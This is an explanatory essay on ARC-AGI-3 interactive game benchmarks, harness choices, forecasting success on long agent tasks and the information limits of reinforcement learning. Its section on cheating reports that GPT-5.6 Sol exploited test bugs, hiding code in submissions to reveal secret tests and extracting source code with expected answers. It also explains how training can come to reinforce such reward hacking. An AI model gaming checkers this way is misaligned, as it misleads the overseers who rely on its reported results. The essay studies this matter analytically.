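Language models can make some initial progress on *NetHack* or a mathematics problem partly because they have read about both. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), released games whose rules no model could have read beforehand. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that reasoning models can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and the field gives exact feedback on whether an answer is right. This is close to verifier's law with reachability as a second condition. The new games give exact feedback, but their designers removed as much of the relevant knowledge as they could.

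### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do, which object the player controls or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement.

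In one game that Fox and colleagues describe, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. The player has to discover this, then plan several runs so that the ghosts hold switches open at the right moments.

Each game starts with an easy tutorial level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. A program detects each win, so the games are about as checkable as Atari games, but the reward is sparse. The only definite sign of progress is reaching a new level, which rarely happens with random play. In one tutorial level, random play wins once in 355 attempts. For other levels, the designers ran random players for a million steps to make sure that luck wasn't enough to win.

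Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier and mostly use different mechanics, so scores on the public and semi-private sets aren't comparable.

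### Counting actions

The score compares the agent's number of actions on a level, a, with a human's number, h, which is roughly the median among people who completed that level:

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

Suppose the human figure for a level is 20 actions. An agent that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

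Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 6 for the last, for a total of 21. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%. If all 55 semi-private games had six levels, an agent could average about 0.5% by matching the human on the first level of six games and failing everything else.

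Only moves in the game count as actions. The model can reason, take notes or run code for as long as its budget allows.

A 2025 preview penalized trial and error much less. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by levels completed, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps a game. The winner trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, and the runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen. Both resemble the exploration methods that worked on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Under the 2026 formula, an agent that takes 5,000 actions where a person needs 50 scores 0.01%. To score well, an agent now has to learn the rules from very few attempts rather than just succeed eventually.

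### From 0.50% to 99.9%

All the scores in this table are from the semi-private set.

| Model | Date, 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Official | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from the April version of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that those two later models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. The first large gains came in July with Anthropic's new model, which also completed five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

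ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both September scores. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets the model use memory features that its developer built. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations.

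The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including "none". With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little. If "none" means that there is no hidden reasoning to preserve, much of the adapter's advantage must come from a better record of the game itself.

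TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, sets Astra's 99.9% on one harness against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the other. On the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter, and about half as many on average. Frontier models tended either to miss the rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even in games it could solve. Despite this efficiency, the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed.

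Later models can hardly improve on 99.9%, but the foundation's competition on the fully private games is still difficult. Each entrant's whole system must run without internet access, so it can't call a model such as Astra. ARC Prize (2026) describes an early prize-winner, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, within a nine-hour limit.

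### Experimenting with a simulator

PRO-LONG, the harness that keeps a searchable log of *NetHack* games, shows how an agent can learn unfamiliar rules. Fox and colleagues tested it on the 25 public games, where a model has no manual to recall. At its most elaborate, the agent's method works like this:

1. **Act and record.** The harness writes every action and the resulting board to a text file.
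2. **Guess the rules.** The model searches the file for informative moments, such as a change of level, and writes a program that predicts the next board from the current board and an action.
3. **Test the guess.** The model replays the recorded actions through its program and compares the predicted boards with the real ones. Where they differ, it revises a rule.
4. **Plan.** The program searches for a route to the goal, and the agent tries that route in the real game.

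Suppose the log contains 200 actions and the program predicts 196 of the resulting boards correctly. If all four errors occurred when a block stood next to a switch, the program is probably wrong about how switches work. Checking the program against the log takes no further actions, so it doesn't lower the model's score.

Planning inside the program also uses no game actions. In m0r0, a public game with two blocks in a maze, the agent found routes of more than 50 actions. With four possible moves at each step, there are about 10^30 sequences of 50 moves. But if each block could stand on 200 squares, there would be only 40,000 combinations of positions, and a search that keeps a record of those it has visited needs to examine each one only once. R-max plans in much the same way once it has a model of its environment. However, a language model can guess a general rule from a few examples, whereas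 R-max has to try each action in each state.

With GPT-5.5, PRO-LONG scored 100% on m0r0 in all five runs. The same coding agent without the automatic log averaged 34.2%. It could still write its own notes and simulators, so the comparison mainly tests the value of a complete record.

Across all the public games, with up to 500 actions each, the log raised the average score by 18.0 percentage points over three models. It helped little in games where the current board shows nearly everything that matters. For GPT-5.5, the researchers also varied what the agent could do with the log:

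| GPT-5.5 on the public games | Average score |
|---|---|
| No log, all tools | 24.0% |
| Log, reading only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log, all tools | 41.2% |

A log that the model could only read helped it no more than the ordinary agent's own notes and code did. Most of the gain came from letting the model run programs on a complete record.

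PRO-LONG's instructions are about 30 lines long and don't require a simulator. A rival harness, WorldModeler, has about 600 lines of instructions for GPT-5.5 to build a simulator and keep it up to date. WorldModeler scored 45.1%, slightly more than PRO-LONG's 41.2%, but it ran each game only once. The model evidently needs fairly little instruction to start experimenting.

PRO-LONG averaged 94.6% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions a game, or 97.4% counting the better of up to two runs. These scores are from the public set, so they don't show that the harness would match Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games.

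Astra did not need to run code in ARC Prize's own harnesses. It wrote its rules and plans in a shorthand it devised during play. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists in order the changes to two coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize tested Astra with PRO-LONG's tools, the model wrote separate programs for a maze, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against the real board.

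DreamerV3 also practises in a simulator, but that simulator is a neural network that took millions of *Minecraft* steps to train. These agents can write a simulator after a few hundred actions because they learned to program and form hypotheses during pretraining. Knowing how to investigate a game can therefore make up for a lack of knowledge about that particular game.

### Games that models may have read about

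Success in a well-known game is much weaker evidence of this ability. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screen images, although it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Players have published detailed guides to *FireRed*, so the model may have already known the route, the map and each creature's strengths. The two tests also used different harnesses, so prior knowledge may explain only part of the gap.

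*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) turns *Pokémon* into a benchmark. The project's abstract (2025) describes one track for competitive battles, in which each player has incomplete information, and another for getting through the role-playing game as quickly as possible. The second track requires a long series of decisions, but a model that has memorized a walkthrough has a big advantage over one that must discover the route.

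Even so, a model can know a game without playing it well. According to a summary by Paper Notes, specialist reinforcement learning methods clearly outperformed general language models in the challenge. The summary also reports that skill in *Pokémon* battles was almost unrelated to what 49 existing language-model benchmarks measure. Models show a similar gap between what they know about *NetHack* and how they play it.

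Text adventures have a similar problem, because solutions to many of the classic ones are online. Yao's GPT-2 agent learned even a single text adventure very slowly, so a general knowledge of English was not enough for that early model to learn the game quickly. A modern model that finished the same game might have found the solution by exploring or recalled it from its training data, so its success would be hard to interpret without checking whether that data included the solution.

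*DiG-bench* (2026) avoids this by using new text games and comparing runs with and without the rules. At least one game went unbeaten even in a run with the rules, so discovering them isn't always the only obstacle. The researchers also wrote five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. On these, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 29 steps to beat a level, compared with 47 for humans, but the medians were almost identical.

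The same model had scored only 0.40% on the semi-private games in March. The comparison is rough because the step counts cover only levels the players beat, and the public games are easier. Still, the model could learn some unfamiliar rules efficiently when the game used short strings of text instead of a large grid.

An agent can need even less experience when it can read the game's code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the source code of several standard control and strategy benchmarks. The agents wrote programs that matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less practice, and in some tasks with none. ARC-AGI-3 is a harder test of exploration because an agent has to infer the game's rules from the results of its actions.

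### Model, harness or training

OpenAI argues that the official harness held its models back. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out much of the game again on every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

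According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize replied that standard conditions without provider-specific settings make comparisons fair. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness helps in comparing models, while testing a product with its normal memory settings better predicts what it can do in use.

A harness designed around the games is more troublesome, because its designer may have supplied the strategy. The foundation tested this with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed using only three public games. In a variant of one other game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another, it scored 0.0% both ways. The harness could help the model use abilities it already had, but only in some games.

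The foundation concludes from such results that seeing the grid isn't what limits models, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception matters more than planning. The Duke result doesn't settle the disagreement. The harness lets the model process the grid with Python, so some of the improvement could come from using code to read the grid.

Training on similar puzzles may also explain part of the rise. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and considers such training plausible. It has no direct evidence, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. This would be expected if some of its improvement were specific to ARC-AGI-3, but the two benchmarks may instead test different skills.

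On an earlier ARC test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the test's number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC data. The foundation also describes how a developer could generate millions of similar tasks, check the answers automatically and train on the successful attempts.

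Developers could do the same with games. Memorising the public games wouldn't explain Astra's semi-private score, but practice on thousands of similar games might have taught it a general way to investigate them. In that case, the rapid rise from 0.50% would partly support verifier's law. The games are easy to check, so a developer could train a model on them once it solved a few of the easiest levels.

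## 2025–2026: Forecasting long tasks that rarely succeed

An ARC-AGI-3 level takes tens or hundreds of actions, and the agent finds out immediately when it passes one. Developers also want to train agents on work that takes a skilled person days. A program can check some of this work, for example by running tests on finished software. But even a perfect checker may do little to help an agent learn such work, because each attempt takes a lot of time and computation, nearly all attempts fail, and the agent has to work out which of its thousands of actions mattered from a single result at the end.

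### A thousand steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability q. The chance of completing the task is then q^1000, which is about one in 23,000 if each step is 99% reliable and about one in three if each is 99.9% reliable.

In the 40-step corridor, a wrong action ended the attempt immediately, so failed attempts used little compute. An agent that writes software may make its fatal mistake at step 50 and carry on to step 1,000, because nothing reveals the mistake until the tests run. Training then uses compute on all 1,000 steps.

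Even when attempts succeed fairly often, it is hard to tell which steps deserve credit or blame. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, a failed attempt at a 1,000-step task contains on average one or two wrong steps and about 998 right ones. If the only reward is for the final result, simple forms of training make all 1,000 steps less likely. The right steps also appear in successful attempts, so these mistaken penalties eventually average out, but only over many attempts.

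This model also makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose each new AI model makes half as many mistakes as the one before:

| Average mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of success | Expected successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | One in 594 million | 0 |
| 10 | One in 23,000 | 0.001 |
| 5 | One in 150 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 1.25 | 29% | 5.7 |
| 0.625 | 54% | 10.7 |

With 20 attempts per model, three models in a row would probably fail every time, and the success rate would then rise to above half over the next three.

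The UK's AI Security Institute saw a jump of this sort in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released that year would break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

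But the jump looks too big for the simple model to explain. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true rate of at least about 78%. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate had been 10%, its successor would have had to make about one-ninth as many mistakes. If mistakes halved every four months, that would take about a year, but the two models came out roughly five months apart. The newer models may have gained a skill the old one lacked, or become better at repairing their mistakes.

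### Agents that recover from mistakes

Agents succeed far more often if they can repair their mistakes. If an agent with 99% reliability notices and fixes nine mistakes in ten, it does as well as one with 99.9% reliability and succeeds once in three attempts instead of once in 23,000.

Mistakes may also cluster in certain attempts. Suppose an agent averages 99% reliability per step on a 1,000-step task, but in one attempt out of 20 it happens to find a good approach and works at 99.9%. It will then succeed about once in 54 attempts. An average error rate can therefore make a long task look much less achievable than it is.

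The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tested the assumption of independent steps on data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it takes a person. METR then fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

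Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success at a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T),

so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which by this formula puts its 80% horizon at 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

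People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. From that rate, the formula predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20%.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk for AI agents too. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton added a parameter k, which turns the formula into

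S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

A k below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimate was below 1 for every model and typically about 0.6, while for people it was about 0.37. The difference is small for short tasks and huge for long ones:

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
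| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times the horizon | One in 1,000 | 6% | 20% |
| 100 times the horizon | One in 10^30 | One in 59,000 | 2% |

With k at 0.6, progress is also easier to anticipate. If a task is 16 times as long as a model's horizon, the horizon has to double four times before the model succeeds half the time. Under constant risk, the model would currently succeed about once in 65,000 attempts, too rarely for anyone to notice. With k at 0.6, it would succeed 2.6% of the time, so a hundred attempts would probably include at least one success.

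These results don't prove that agents recover from mistakes. METR's data compare tasks of different lengths and don't show when in an attempt the agent went wrong. Ord had noted in 2025 that a mixture of tasks, some easier per minute than others, would produce the same pattern even if agents never recovered. The far ends of the curve are also mostly guesswork. METR's formula fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two give estimates that differ twentyfold for the length of task at which an agent is 99% reliable.

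OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work are consistent with Hamilton's. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the risk of failure were constant over time, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, also a much smaller drop than constant risk predicts. But researchers choose which tasks to give to an agent, and they may hand over only the more routine long ones.

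*Agent economics*, a forum post, argues that if the risk of failure is constant, an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's wages grow only in proportion. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a successful four-hour task would cost 32 times as much as a successful one-hour task. With k at 0.6, it would cost about 10 times as much, still far more than the fourfold rise in wages.

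### One bit per attempt

Ord gives another reason to expect long tasks to be hard to train on. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how much information a model receives in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. He measures this information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

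In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then receives the real one. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. By late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well, so each one supplies perhaps three bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model writes its entire attempt and then receives at most one bit.

| Training | Tokens written per verdict | Information per token |
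|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | At most 16 bits |
| Pretraining, later | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning with long reasoning | Over 10,000 | Under 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks of about 1.5 human hours | About 1 million | Under 0.000001 bits |

The last row is partly a guess, because METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens a task, most of which may have been input, and Ord assumes that a million were output. He concludes that training on tasks at the edge of a model's ability offers around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining. If a project takes a month, the model would get at most one bit of information a month.

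Even one bit is possible only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average verdict carries

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 1% that is 0.08 bits. At one success in 23,000 it is about 0.0007, so the learner needs some 1,450 attempts for a single bit. With a million tokens per attempt, that bit costs about 1.5 billion tokens.

Ord cautions that he has calculated only an upper limit, since a model may not learn everything that either kind of training offers. He also notes that bits differ in value. Knowing whether a week's work succeeded is usually much more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

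The *Manufactoria* experiment suggests that how useful each bit is matters a great deal. At one success in 10,000, the roughly 345,000 pass-or-fail verdicts that Sun and colleagues' model received before its success rate rose sharply would have carried about 500 bits. Late in pretraining, the model would get as much information from fewer than 200 tokens of text. The 500 bits were enough because pretraining and partial credit had already brought the model close to a solution. Each attempt was a short program, so making 345,000 of them was feasible, as it would not be for a week-long project.

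### Ways around the shortage

Checking intermediate steps helps more than the count of bits suggests. Ord accepts that partial credit could raise the ceiling but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. But if a program checks the 1,000-step task every 100 steps, an agent with 99% reliability per step passes the first checkpoint in 37% of attempts, so it has successes to learn from immediately. Each check also covers 100 steps instead of 1,000. The difficulty is finding checkpoints that lead the agent to the goal, which *Pitfall*'s small penalties failed to do.

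Shorter tasks can do the same job. An agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds about half the time on a 69-step task, and a pass-or-fail result is most informative at that success rate. If practice raises its reliability to 99.9%, it can move on to tasks of about 690 steps. Ord notes that developers trained on shorter reasoning first, when the model learned more from each token. As in *Manufactoria*, though, the easier tasks have to teach the skills that the longer ones need, and a week's work may depend on a plan that one-hour tasks never require.

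Researchers agree less about transfer, the use of skills learned on one task in another. Ord thinks reinforcement learning gives models great depth in whatever they practise but little breadth. DeepMind hoped its Atari agents would carry skills from one game to the next, but found that learning one game usually interfered with learning another. A language model transferred skills better in Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball tests, but mostly when the kind of solution stayed the same.

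A better base model raises the success rate before reinforcement learning starts, and may also make each attempt cheaper. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. He thinks such increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

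OpenAI's claims about its November model are consistent with Epoch's point about cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The test gave partial credit, so the scores could reflect progress on assignments that neither model completed.

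### What the time horizons show

If long tasks teach models so little, progress on them should slow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. In early 2026, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons* predicted this slowdown for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

The slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026. From 2019 to 2025, METR's 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months, and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This is good evidence against any strong claim that sparse verdicts stop progress on long tasks.

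It is weaker evidence against Ord's own view. He expects reinforcement learning to work well on the kinds of task that developers train models on, and METR's tasks are mostly of that kind. The same update added tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that skill at checkable tasks carries over only partly to tasks that call for judgment, though those tasks might also be hard for AI for other reasons.

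METR warns that it measures long horizons poorly. In its January update, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* adds that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and that METR considers results in that range unstable. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. METR added longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

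Results from everyday work are much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear requests and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give 80% horizons that are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

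Part of the gap comes from how people time the work. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them. If so, METR's horizons are a better guide to when AI will complete a checkable task than to when it will do the job that task came from.

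### Successes that come from cheating

When honest successes are rare, flaws in the checker can also distort training. Suppose an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can finish a task honestly in 1,000 steps, or in 20 steps by reading the hidden answers. Even if it tries to cheat in only one attempt out of 100, it will earn about 190 rewards by cheating for each one it earns honestly, so training will mostly reinforce cheating. The problem gets worse as the honest route gets longer relative to the cheat, so long tasks need better checkers than short ones.

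METR ran into the problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On its standard setup, it detected more cheating by this model than by any public model before it. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

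| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several informative long tasks, so it doesn't solve the problem. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

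### What to measure before making a forecast

People who know these tests well, including some at the AI Security Institute, have still set their forecasts too low. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that software forecasts made in mid-January 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. A forecaster should measure three things before predicting when AI will master a checkable task.

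A few failures are weak evidence about a model's current success rate. If a model fails 12 times in a row, its true success rate could still be over 20%. Three hundred failures in a row would put it below about 1%. Testing shorter versions of the task also helps, because it shows how quickly success falls as the task gets longer. Someone should also read the successful attempts to make sure the agent did the task and didn't exploit the checker.

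GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated network cost $168. At that price, a million dollars buys about 6,000 attempts, enough for a 95% chance of at least one success if the true success rate is at least one in 2,000. If the price drops by two-thirds, the same budget gives that chance at a success rate of one in 6,000. The forecast should therefore allow for falling prices as well as better models.

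If a program can score partial progress, developers can start training long before the first complete success, and forecasters can follow the trend while no attempt has fully succeeded. But the partial score has to predict completion, and dungeon depth in *NetHack* predicts it poorly. Completing intermediate stages required for a win, with a character strong enough to continue, would be a much better sign that a win is near.
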